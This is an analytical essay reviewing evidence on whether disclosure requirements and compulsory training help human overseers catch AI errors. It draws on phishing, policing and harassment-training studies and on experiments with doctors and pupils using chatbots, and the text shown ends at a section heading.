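Suppose a painting is worth £100 and a dealer with an interest in the sale would normally value it at £120. After revealing that interest, the dealer says £140. The client takes off £10 to allow for the bias and settles on £130, which is worse than the £120 that the client would have believed without any disclosure. (These figures are invented.)

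Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers might do this. Advisers who expect clients to discount their advice may inflate it to compensate. They may also feel that having given fair warning makes it acceptable to push harder, an effect called moral licence. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments.

Other laboratory experiments have had more encouraging results. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that many of these experiments are unrealistic because they make it obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. A biased doctor usually believes their own advice, so a patient has no clear lie to detect. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the objection is reasonable. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in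 which advisers had a reputation to protect. They warn that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and add that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

The clients' failure to discount enough is the more direct concern for AI overseers. A caseworker who learns that a score is biased still has to decide how far to adjust for it, and most warnings don't include a number. The advisers' behavior does not carry over to a scoring formula, which does not inflate its scores because someone has attached a warning to it. The people who build and sell the formula may feel less obliged to fix a weakness once they have told customers about it, but these experiments did not test that.

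### When disclosure changes the discloser

The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015) is a series of essays on Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, and some contributors think the book goes too far. One argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overlooked how disclosure affects the organisations that must disclose. After the US health insurance programme Medicare published ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at centres with bad ratings, although the ratings had no effect on overall patient numbers. When water companies had to report contamination to their customers, large ones cut their total violations by 30 to 44%, even though few customers could switch supplier. Car makers that had to publish their vehicles' rollover risk began to measure that risk better and reduce it.

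These examples are a serious problem for the view that disclosure fails because nobody reads it. They are weaker evidence that disclosure works, because a dialysis centre that has an unusually bad year will tend to do better the next year anyway, and the essay doesn't explain how the dialysis research ruled this out.

Another critic in The Regulatory Review points to energy labels and company accounts as disclosures that seem to work. The critic also objects that the book mixes legally required disclosures with terms that companies write to protect themselves. The distinction is sound but can be hard to draw in practice. A law may require a hospital to inform its patients, and the hospital's lawyers then decide what the form looks like.

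If disclosure duties also change how AI providers behave, Article 13 could reduce errors before an overseer sees anything. A provider must measure a system's accuracy in order to state it, and may fix some of the problems it finds. The dialysis centres and water companies had to worry about how they looked to the public, but the pressure on an AI provider would depend on whether customers, regulators or journalists compared the figures.

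In *TMI?*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, Bubb (2015) accepts most of the criticism of disclosures that aim to inform, but argues that some disclosures influence people without teaching them much. When Starbucks cafés began to post calorie counts, average calories per purchase fell by 6%, although customers' knowledge of the counts did not improve significantly. A study of Canada's graphic cigarette warnings estimated that they cut the share of people who smoke by 12 to 20%.

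This kind of influence is useful when nearly everyone should move in the same direction, but it works badly for correcting beliefs. Bubb shows this with a survey that asked smokers how many in every 100 smokers will die of a smoking-related illness. The right answer is about 50. Some 41.5% guessed too low, so a frightening picture would tend to bring their estimates closer to the truth. The other 58.5% were already right or too pessimistic, and the same picture would tend to make their estimates less accurate.

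This may not matter for public health, since fewer people smoke either way, but a vivid warning about AI mistakes could make an overseer as indiscriminately suspicious as the one in the invented example.

Bubb concludes that researchers should test each disclosure instead of presuming that disclosure fails. That seems right, but tests can also give misleading results.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

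In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display to customers. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Their study became a standard example of disclosure that works. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once cited it as a model of simplification. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted grades. Later researchers looked for debates about the grades, and in 61% of those they found, officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness.

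Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the Los Angeles data to design a trial of grades they had planned to run around Seattle, and reported the results in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Jin and Leslie had used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues collected records from 1983 to 2009 and found that southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the grades began. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling.

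Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test by applying the original method to other southern California counties, where grading had not changed. It produced almost the same "effect" there, so the method was probably measuring something other than grading, in this case the end of the outbreak. They also found a flaw in the original statistical model, and the effect disappeared when they corrected it.

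Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stood by their conclusion. They reported that admissions in Los Angeles fell clearly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested the second result may be because the grades also improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. That could have happened, but it can't explain why admissions began to fall years before the grades existed. The outbreak explains both the timing and the similar fall in nearby counties.

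Grades may still improve health. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues noted that a few outbreaks cause most of these admissions, so better methods could miss a substantial effect. They also did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that after hygiene scores appeared on the review site Yelp, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants in San Francisco fell by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get another.

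The grades seem to have changed behaviour, but whether they improved health remains unproven. Higher inspection scores don't prove that they did, because inspectors can become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project mentions research that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Anyone who judges AI oversight by how many staff pass a test, or how often they override the system, could make the same mistake. Wrong decisions about benefits are comparable to hospital admissions, on which an effect was much harder to establish.

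### How overseers differ from patients and consumers

Comparing overseers with patients is in some ways too pessimistic. A patient typically faces an unfamiliar choice once, often while ill and frightened. An overseer uses the same system for months, and her employer can pay her to study its limits, discuss them with her and test her again later. She can also learn from experience if someone tells her which of her decisions were wrong. Many benefits offices don't give this feedback, so an overseer there may repeat the same mistake for years with growing confidence.

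Repetition also discourages reading. Suppose a caseworker handles 40 cases a day and each shows the same warning. Reading it properly for 15 seconds each time would take 10 minutes a day, and she would learn nothing new after the first morning. Most people would stop reading it, which would be reasonable until a case came up where the warning applied. Notices about data protection, fraud and computer security also compete for her attention. Her attention is like Ben-Shahar's overgrazed common, except that one employer controls most of the notices and could reduce them.

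Patients are probably more motivated to understand a disclosure than AI overseers are. People with cancer have a very strong reason to understand their treatment, yet many still have serious misconceptions about it. When an overseer skips a warning, the claimant suffers the consequences. Professional pride or fear of discipline might motivate overseers enough to compensate, but a long queue weakens the effect of both.

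Patients can also rely on their doctors. In one study that Bubb takes from the book, half of the patients wanted their doctor to decide, and a patient who signs without reading and trusts a good doctor may do well. An overseer who trusts an AI system in the same way removes the check she is there to provide, so leaving information unread is more dangerous when an overseer does it than when a patient does.

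Consent also respects a person's right to decide what happens to her own body, so a clear explanation can be worth giving even if it changes nobody's mind. Instructions given to an AI overseer have no such separate value, so there is little reason to require them unless they lead to fewer wrong decisions, either directly or by making the provider improve its system.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, that nothing is lost by abandoning a disclosure that doesn't work. This remedy is harder to apply to overseers than their criticism of disclosure, because a caseworker can't tell from a claimant's file that the score is unreliable for people with gaps in their work history. Someone who knows has to tell her, and the consent trials suggest that a conversation with a few questions at the end would do more good than another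 form to sign.

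## Does compulsory workplace training change what people do?

Many employers go beyond a conversation and a quiz and require staff to take a course. Researchers have measured how several kinds of compulsory training affect behaviour. The closest parallel to training AI overseers is training against phishing, which is the use of fake emails to trick people into revealing passwords or installing harmful software. An office worker has to spot an occasional fake among many real emails, much as a caseworker has to spot an occasional wrong score among many right ones.

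Employers send staff fake phishing emails to test whether they can spot real ones. Anyone who clicks the link typically lands on a web page that explains the mistake and how to avoid it next time.

### Phishing tests at a hospital system

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a healthcare organisation in California. (Grant Ho, the lead author, did not write the restaurant study.) Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups. Employees who clicked on a link saw an error message if they were in the control group and a training page if they were in one of the other four. Two groups got a static page, and two got an interactive one with questions. One page of each type used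 a general example, and the other used the email that the employee had just fallen for.

The training reduced the click rate by a small but statistically significant 1.7 percentage points. Across ten test emails, the control group clicked just under 14% of the time and the trained groups about 12%. The click rates in the table are simple averages over the ten emails.

| Group | Average click rate | Median time on the page | Training sessions completed |
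|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.8% | – | – |
| Static, general example | 12.2% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| Static, own email | 12.0% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
| Interactive, general example | 11.9% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| Interactive, own email | 12.1% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

More than half of all training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and in many of them the employee closed the page at once. Few people saw the training in any one test, because only those who clicked were shown it. About a tenth of the staff clicked in a typical test, though 56% clicked at least once over the eight months.

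The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a password-reset notice, compared with 30.8% for a message about holiday policy. An employer that compared click rates before and after a course, without a control group, could easily credit the course for a drop caused by an easier test email. A deployer that tests overseers by planting known errors among real cases could make the same mistake.

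Ho and colleagues found one encouraging result for interactive training. Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later test than those who received one but didn't finish it. Completing a static session brought no such benefit. People who finish a course may be more careful than people who don't, but the researchers argue that this would have lowered the odds for those who completed static sessions too.

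That argument is weak because employees who finished the interactive page may have been more careful to begin with than those who finished the static one. They had to answer every question, whereas the static page required only a click on a button at the bottom. The random comparison avoids this problem and shows almost no difference between the formats. Interactive training may help people who finish it, but the experiment doesn't show that an employer would gain much by making everyone finish it.

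UC San Diego Health also requires all employees to take an online security course every year, much as Texas now requires many government employees to take an AI course. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken the course and how often they clicked. Those who had completed it in the past month did about as well as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The study had no untrained group, so the course may have had a benefit that lasts for years. A benefit that fades within months would probably have shown up. In other studies, scores on security quizzes do fall back to their old level after four or five months.

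The experiment also measured only one of the two kinds of error that matter for an overseer. The researchers counted clicks on fake emails, but not the genuine emails that employees ignored because they looked suspicious. Some of the 1.7-point gain may therefore come from employees becoming more suspicious of all emails, not better at telling fake ones from genuine ones.

### Training or just a reminder?

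An earlier experiment found that training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company that sent eight test emails to 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for a test, for example by entering their password, and the other half saw no training. Those in the training group clicked on about 6.1% of the emails, compared with 5.2% in the other group. They also took 27% more dangerous actions, such as entering a password.

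The researchers suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a survey after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had just protected them from a real attack. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative. Static pages did not raise click rates in San Diego, which suggests that they are not harmful everywhere. In both experiments, the page changed the click rate by less than two percentage points.

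Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to find out which part of the training has an effect. They sent three test emails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some employees who failed a test saw the usual training page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Some got both, and a control group got neither and never learned that they had failed. The table shows how many of the people who failed at least one test failed another, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

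| Response to a failed test | People who failed at least once | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 30 (23.6%) | 10 (7.9%) |
| Training page | 151 | 32 (21.2%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Email | 136 | 19 (14.0%) | 2 (1.5%) |
| Training page and email | 143 | 19 (13.3%) | 1 (0.7%) |

Both the page and the email significantly reduced repeated failures. The email worked at least as well as the page, and adding the page to it made little difference. Lain and colleagues conclude that training works mainly by reminding people of the threat, and that people fall for phishing because they aren't paying attention rather than because they lack knowledge. In interviews, even employees who had failed several tests said they had learned nothing new from the training.

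The evidence that the training content adds little is fairly good, although the numbers are small. The case for reminders is weaker because the email also contained a threat and notified the manager of the failure, and any of the three could have made people more careful. A deployer could copy the whole combination but would need a way to find out when an overseer had missed an error.

The company also tried making people complete the training after a second failure, and found no significant improvement. But there were only three test emails, so these people had at most one test left on which to improve. Promising a box of chocolates for reporting phishing emails didn't help either.

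Laboratory studies, however, mostly find that phishing training helps, and Ho and colleagues cite one in which people spent 15 minutes on it. Volunteers in a laboratory have little else to do, while an employee who clicks on a test email is usually in the middle of other work. An overseer with a queue of claims is also busy, and would probably get more from a course if her employer set aside time for it.

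### Harassment training

Managers and other staff may respond differently to training on the same subject. In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) studied 805 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Harassment training became common in that period, partly because it helped employers defend against lawsuits. By 2002, 82% of the workplaces trained managers and 64% trained employees.

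It is hard to tell whether such training reduces harassment, because a good course may increase complaints by helping people recognise what is happening to them. Dobbin and Kalev therefore measured the share of managers who were women, reasoning that harassment often drives women to leave their jobs.

After workplaces began to train managers, the shares of white, black and Asian-American women in management rose significantly. In the workplaces with the fewest women managers, white women's share rose by an estimated 16%, for example from 5% of managers to about 5.8%. Training employees had no such benefit, and white women's share of management fell after it began, mainly in workplaces where women already held the most management jobs.

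Dobbin and Kalev attribute the difference to what the courses typically teach. Managers learn to recognise harassment and step in, which treats them as allies of the victims, while employees get a list of forbidden acts and punishments, which treats them as suspects. In laboratory studies of courses like the one for employees, men who were already more inclined to harass often scored worse afterwards.

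This explanation is plausible, but the data record which courses a workplace had, not what they taught. Managers also have more power to act than other employees. A manager who notices harassment can move the harasser or start an investigation, while a junior colleague who has taken the same course can do much less. An AI overseer who is not allowed to override the system is similarly limited.

The study is observational, so it can't establish that the training caused the changes. Dobbin and Kalev compared each workplace with itself over time and adjusted for many other personnel policies, but employers chose when to start training. A new chief executive who took harassment seriously might have introduced a course for managers and promoted more women in the same year. Dobbin and Kalev also tested whether the training was simply a signal that the employer wanted more women in management. If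 so, diversity training for managers should have had a similar effect, and it didn't. That makes the signalling explanation less likely, but a new chief executive could still have caused both changes. The data also predate widespread online courses, which may work less well if people click through them as they do with phishing training.

### De-escalation training in the police

The strongest evidence that a compulsory course can change behaviour comes from the police in Louisville, Kentucky. In 2019 the department trained 1,049 officers over two eight-hour days in de-escalation, which means calming a tense encounter so that officers need less force or none. The programme combines lectures and discussion with videos of real cases and practice scenarios, according to the US Department of Justice's CrimeSolutions profile, *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation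 Training*.

Louisville's police department trained its nine patrol divisions in three groups, one after another in random order. For much of the year, researchers could compare trained divisions with those still waiting. They estimated that the training reduced the number of people on whom officers used force by 28%. Injuries fell by 26% among citizens and by 36% among officers. Officers used force on 458 people in 2018, so a 28% cut would spare about 130 people a year.

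*Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training* (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2020), the evaluators' own report, contains some reasons for caution. Use of force had already fallen from about 51 cases a month in 2010–2014 to about 40 in 2015–2018, after the department changed its rules on force. The department also changed its rules on traffic stops during the training year. Comparing divisions in the same month removes the effect of anything that changed across the whole city. But after November 2019 every division had completed the course, so there was no untrained division to compare them with in the last five months of data, which include the start of the pandemic. With only three groups, an unusual year in one or two divisions could also have affected the estimate considerably.

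The researchers also relied on the department's own records of force and injuries. If the course made officers less willing to report minor incidents, some of the recorded fall could come from underreporting. Even so, this is much better evidence than most training has, and use of force is much closer than a quiz score to the harm the training should prevent.

The Indianapolis police department later tried a cheaper version, giving 1,563 officers a single eight-hour day of training without the practice scenarios. City Journal's *Police De-Escalation Training* (2026) reports that use of force there fell by about a fifth. But that article and *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication* (McLean, Bussey and colleagues, 2026) both describe the overall research as mixed. Few evaluations measure whether officers use the skills they learned, according to *Does De-Escalation Training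 Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?*, a blog post about the experiment by McLean and colleagues. Without that information, researchers can't tell whether a course with no effect taught the wrong skills or failed to get officers to use the right ones.

Lawmakers required de-escalation training for police without waiting for this evidence. *Reassessing Police De-Escalation Training* (Engel and Cherkauskas, 2026) describes a 2020 review that found 64 evaluations of such training, mostly in nursing and psychiatry, and none in policing. By 2024, at least 18 US states required it for police officers. The training may turn out to be worth requiring, but a legal requirement is poor evidence that a course works.

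### Which features make training work?

Practice on realistic cases is the most obvious difference between the Louisville course and a web page, but the evidence doesn't isolate its effect. Indianapolis had a similar reduction without the scenarios. That comparison is only suggestive, because Indianapolis also promoted de-escalation through other courses and policies, as Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training*. The phishing experiments don't isolate the effect of practice either, since the test emails gave the control groups practice too. The San Diego experiment isolated one kind of realism by comparing pages about the employee's own email with pages about a general example. The two kinds of page did equally well, but most people closed them within seconds.

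The evidence for feedback is stronger. In the Swiss experiment, people who learned that they had failed a test did better on later ones than people who never found out. But every group that got feedback also got a threat or a training page, so the effect of feedback alone is unknown. In the earlier experiment by Lain and colleagues, employees who were told that they had correctly reported a phishing email went on to report more emails. That comparison isn't fully random, because only people who reported at least one malicious email could receive the praise, and they may have been keener reporters anyway.

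People forget their training, which is a reason to repeat it, but there is less evidence that repetition helps than one might expect. In Indianapolis, officers' attitudes improved right after the course, but many had returned to their old level four months later. None of these studies randomly gave some people a refresher course and others none. In San Diego, employees who completed more training sessions were slightly more likely to click on later tests. Only people who kept failing could complete several sessions, so this result doesn't show that repetition is harmful.

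Teaching a specific behaviour may help. The Louisville course taught officers a "tactical pause", stopping to plan if it is safe, and a "reaction gap", keeping enough distance to have time to respond. Officers said they used the reaction gap more than any other skill from the course, but they came to see the course's general decision-making model as less useful. These self-reports don't show which skill reduced the use of force.

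*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a better test, a 2017 field experiment with 355 university students and staff. Jensen and colleagues gave some of them mindfulness training, which aims to make people pay closer attention, and gave others more rules for recognising phishing. Ten days later, the mindfulness group was less likely to fall for a test email than the rules group or an untrained group. The experiment compared the two kinds of training directly, but it used only one email and a short delay. A similar habit for an overseer might be to form her own view of a case before looking at the score.

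Supervisor support seems important, but Louisville achieved its results without much of it. More than 40% of officers there said their supervisor reinforced the training once a month or less. In Indianapolis, fewer than 15% of officers reported weekly reinforcement. Dobbin and Kalev cite a study of the US military in which women who thought their leaders were making an honest effort to stop harassment found the training more effective and reported less harassment. This is a correlation, and women who experience less harassment may judge their leaders more favorably.

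Supervisors and police chiefs can also change the rules people work under. Engel and Cherkauskas report fewer shootings in police departments that require officers to file a report whenever they point a gun at someone. This is a correlation too, and those departments may be more careful in other ways. But the rule applies when an officer decides whether to point a gun, so it doesn't depend on what the officer remembers from a course.

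## Does AI training help people catch AI errors?

Training people to catch AI errors is easier to evaluate than police training, because researchers can plant mistakes in an AI system's advice and count how often people accept them. Several teams have done this, mostly with doctors, students and paid online volunteers. Their results conflict, and some of the training made people reject more good advice without clearly helping them catch bad advice.

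### Doctors with 20 hours of training

The longest course in these experiments lasted 20 hours and taught doctors what large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed the course, and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

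Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, which reproduces the trial's registration, these errors were subtle but "should be identifiable by trained doctors".

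Graders who didn't know which advice a doctor had seen scored both the diagnosis and the reasoning. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). Doctors with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others.

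Those averages understate the harm from the flawed advice, because they include three cases where both groups saw good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the doctors with flawed advice got the diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. That figure may include doctors who never saw the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

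The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it and Qazi and colleagues compared only good advice with bad advice. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. The trial does show that people can complete a fairly long course, including lessons on evaluating AI output, and still be misled by errors they should be able to recognise. A certificate from such a course is therefore poor evidence that an overseer will catch errors.

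In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute the label "automation bias". The label implies that the doctors checked the advice too little, but their scores don't measure how much they checked. Some doctors may have accepted the flawed advice at a glance, while others may have studied it and found it convincing, as they might have if a senior colleague had made the same mistake. The scores can't separate these explanations because no group in the trial got the flawed advice from a human.

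The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Doctors who checked too little might benefit from a reminder at the right moment. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the same team, tested this kind of nudge on 72 AI-trained doctors. Doctors who checked carefully and still believed the advice would need more medical knowledge or an independent source to compare it with, and a course on how chatbots work provides neither.

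### What trained doctors gain from AI

A doctor who ignored ChatGPT would have avoided every planted error but also lost its good advice, and that loss can be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the same team randomly gave some AI-trained doctors access to a language model and limited the rest to conventional resources. Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

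The model on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they must have failed to use some of its good advice, whether because they rejected it, didn't ask for it or wrote poor prompts. But accepting all its advice would not have been ideal either. In a statement about the trial, LUMS reports that doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and context that the AI seems to have missed. A doctor who could tell those cases from the rest would have beaten the model, but after 20 hours of training, these doctors evidently couldn't do so reliably.

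LUMS concludes that training in evaluating AI output is essential. That may be true, but this trial didn't test it because, again, every doctor had taken the course.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an American trial of 50 doctors, recruited by medical specialty rather than AI training. The median score was 76% with a language model and 74% without, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and the difference was not statistically significant. The gain in Pakistan was much larger, but the course may have had little to do with it. Doctors who had the model scored about the same in both trials, 71% in Pakistan and 76% in America, while those without it scored 43% and 74%, so the doctors in Pakistan had more to gain from AI.

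### Short texts about AI

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, compared trained and untrained pupils among 36 in their last year of high school in Estonia. All of them read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. A randomly chosen group also read about how it works, its limits and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. This group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, compared with 0.9 minutes for the others.

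The pupils then got eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT, and decided whether to use that answer. Four of the answers were wrong. Trained pupils accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers and untrained pupils 55.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But trained pupils rejected 36.8% of the right answers and untrained pupils 19.1%, a statistically significant difference.

Overall, trained pupils made the correct choice about 57% of the time and untrained pupils about 63%. The sensitivity measure d′, calculated from the group averages, is 0.37 for trained pupils and 0.73 for untrained pupils. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few pupils, but they suggest that training made pupils more suspicious of the AI, not better at telling its errors from its correct answers.

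ChatGPT was wrong on half of these puzzles, and that suspicion would do more harm with a more accurate AI system. Suppose both groups kept their rates of acceptance and checked 1,000 outputs from a system that was wrong 5% of the time. The trained pupils would catch about 4 more errors than the untrained ones and reject about 168 more correct outputs. They would have to become much less suspicious with experience for the training to be worthwhile.

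Even when pupils rejected a wrong answer, they usually did not find the right one. They chose from four other answers, one of which was right, and across both groups they picked it in 22 of 69 cases, or 32%. Guessing would have given 25%. The puzzles were hard, though, and a caseworker who rejects a benefit score may know much better what should replace it.

The text may have done so little because pupils already knew about ChatGPT's limits. Those who read it reported learning more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limits. They also spent no longer on their decisions. Pupils who took more time tended to accept fewer wrong answers, but also to reject more right ones. This correlation may not be causal, since hard puzzles take longer and are easier to get wrong, but it gives little reason to think that slowing overseers down would be enough.

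Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who had read the training text in under 30 seconds. That was reasonable in a test of whether the text works when people read it. But an employer's results would include staff who skip the text, and most staff in the phishing experiments skipped theirs.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied less on a model's wrong advice after a short text warned them that the model did worse on unfamiliar data. Chiang and Yin continued this research in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022).

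Chiang and Yin's text may have worked because it described one specific weakness that people could look for. The Estonian text described many weaknesses of chatbots in general, and a pupil who knows that chatbots make reasoning errors still has to find the error in the puzzle. Puppart and Aru suggest another possible reason, which is that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, and people may trust a real chatbot differently.

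General warnings can work well when suspicion is always the right response. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. A brief warning that chatbots can be set up to persuade and may present facts selectively cut the change in people's beliefs by about half. It did not significantly reduce their trust in AI more broadly. Because every chatbot in the experiment was instructed to persuade, participants did not have to work out which ones to resist, whereas an overseer must work out which outputs to distrust.

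### Practice with real mistakes

A longer session with practice had more promising results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models generate text and why they fail, then worked in small groups. Each group received a task and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

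Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out important information, so they tended to produce poor answers. The researchers didn't tell the pupils this.

| Measure | Workshop | No workshop | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% | Yes |
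| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% | No |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% | Yes |
| Average score on the problems (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 | Yes |

Pupils from the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Pupils without the workshop tended to do worse when they replaced a complete prompt with one of their own, but workshop pupils did not. This is encouraging for overseers, who must also replace what they reject with something better.

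The evidence on error discrimination is less clear than it appears in the table. The workshop reduced acceptance of incomplete prompts by 15 points and of complete ones by 5, but the difference between these reductions was not statistically significant. Pupils' sensitivity to incomplete prompts rose from 0.28 to 0.53, but this rise was not significant either. The workshop may have helped pupils act on their doubts, as Clerc and colleagues suggest, without much improving their judgment of when to doubt.

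The design also leaves other explanations open. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable instead of assigning pupils at random, and didn't measure how good the pupils were at science beforehand. A class with a better science teacher could have done better without any workshop. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were the less motivated ones, their absence would have raised the workshop group's average.

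Videos seem to have had less effect than the workshop. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Sixty adults ranked items by their usefulness in a survival scenario, discussed the ranking with a chatbot and then gave a final ranking. Everyone watched a video about AI literacy and sycophancy. Some then got general prompting tips, and others got tips for avoiding sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism.

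The special tips made the chatbot much less likely to put a user's wrong items in exactly the same positions. But it repeated wrong items about as often as before, and the final rankings did not improve significantly in either group. The experiment also shows that an overseer who tells a chatbot what she thinks before asking for its view may get her own mistake back and treat it as confirmation. A lesson on checking outputs might miss this problem.

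Feedback on every practice case did not help in *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024). The study's 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, they gave their own answer, saw an AI system's verdict with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and then gave a final answer. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants practised on eight more. For each of these, they corrected the highlighted explanation, judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the correct answer. The control group judged the same number of reviews without feedback.

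After the practice, participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. They switched from a wrong initial answer to the AI's right one in 30% of cases, down from 38%, and kept a right initial answer when the AI was wrong in 61% of cases, down from 64%. So they showed no sign of having learned when to trust the AI. The AI was right about 80% of the time, so participants would have done considerably better by accepting its every verdict.

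He and colleagues suspect that the practice gave people a bad impression of the AI, which was wrong on four of the eight practice reviews but on only two in every ten of the others. Participants who saw its mistakes first became especially reluctant to switch to its correct advice, doing so in 29% of cases after the practice, down from 43% before. But the changes did not differ significantly between the groups, including the one with no feedback, so the practice may not be the only cause. The session took about 51 minutes, and participants may have got tired.

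The practice cases had a high error rate, which saves training time but may lead trainees to expect errors that often. If an AI system is wrong 5% of the time, a realistic set needs about 80 cases to include four errors. Telling trainees the true rate might help, though He and colleagues did not test this.

An experiment with an older kind of automation had a clearer result. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced the system failing to raise an alarm, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced a failure later made fewer omission errors (missing a problem because the system didn't flag it), but just as many commission errors (following a wrong recommendation) as the others.

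This suggests that experiencing a failure prepares people better than hearing about it, but only for that kind of failure. The trainees had practised with missing alarms, not wrong diagnoses. A caseworker who accepts a wrong score makes a commission error, so practice with cases that the system failed to flag might not help her. But the experiment was small and doesn't show whether practice with wrong diagnoses would have reduced commission errors.

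A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If "prevented" means eliminated, that fits the evidence from Pakistan. But the review counts omission errors as a result of automation bias, and training reduced those errors in the study by Bahner and colleagues. For an employer, it is more useful to ask whether training can make automation bias rarer, and that seems to depend on the training.

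### Training and confidence

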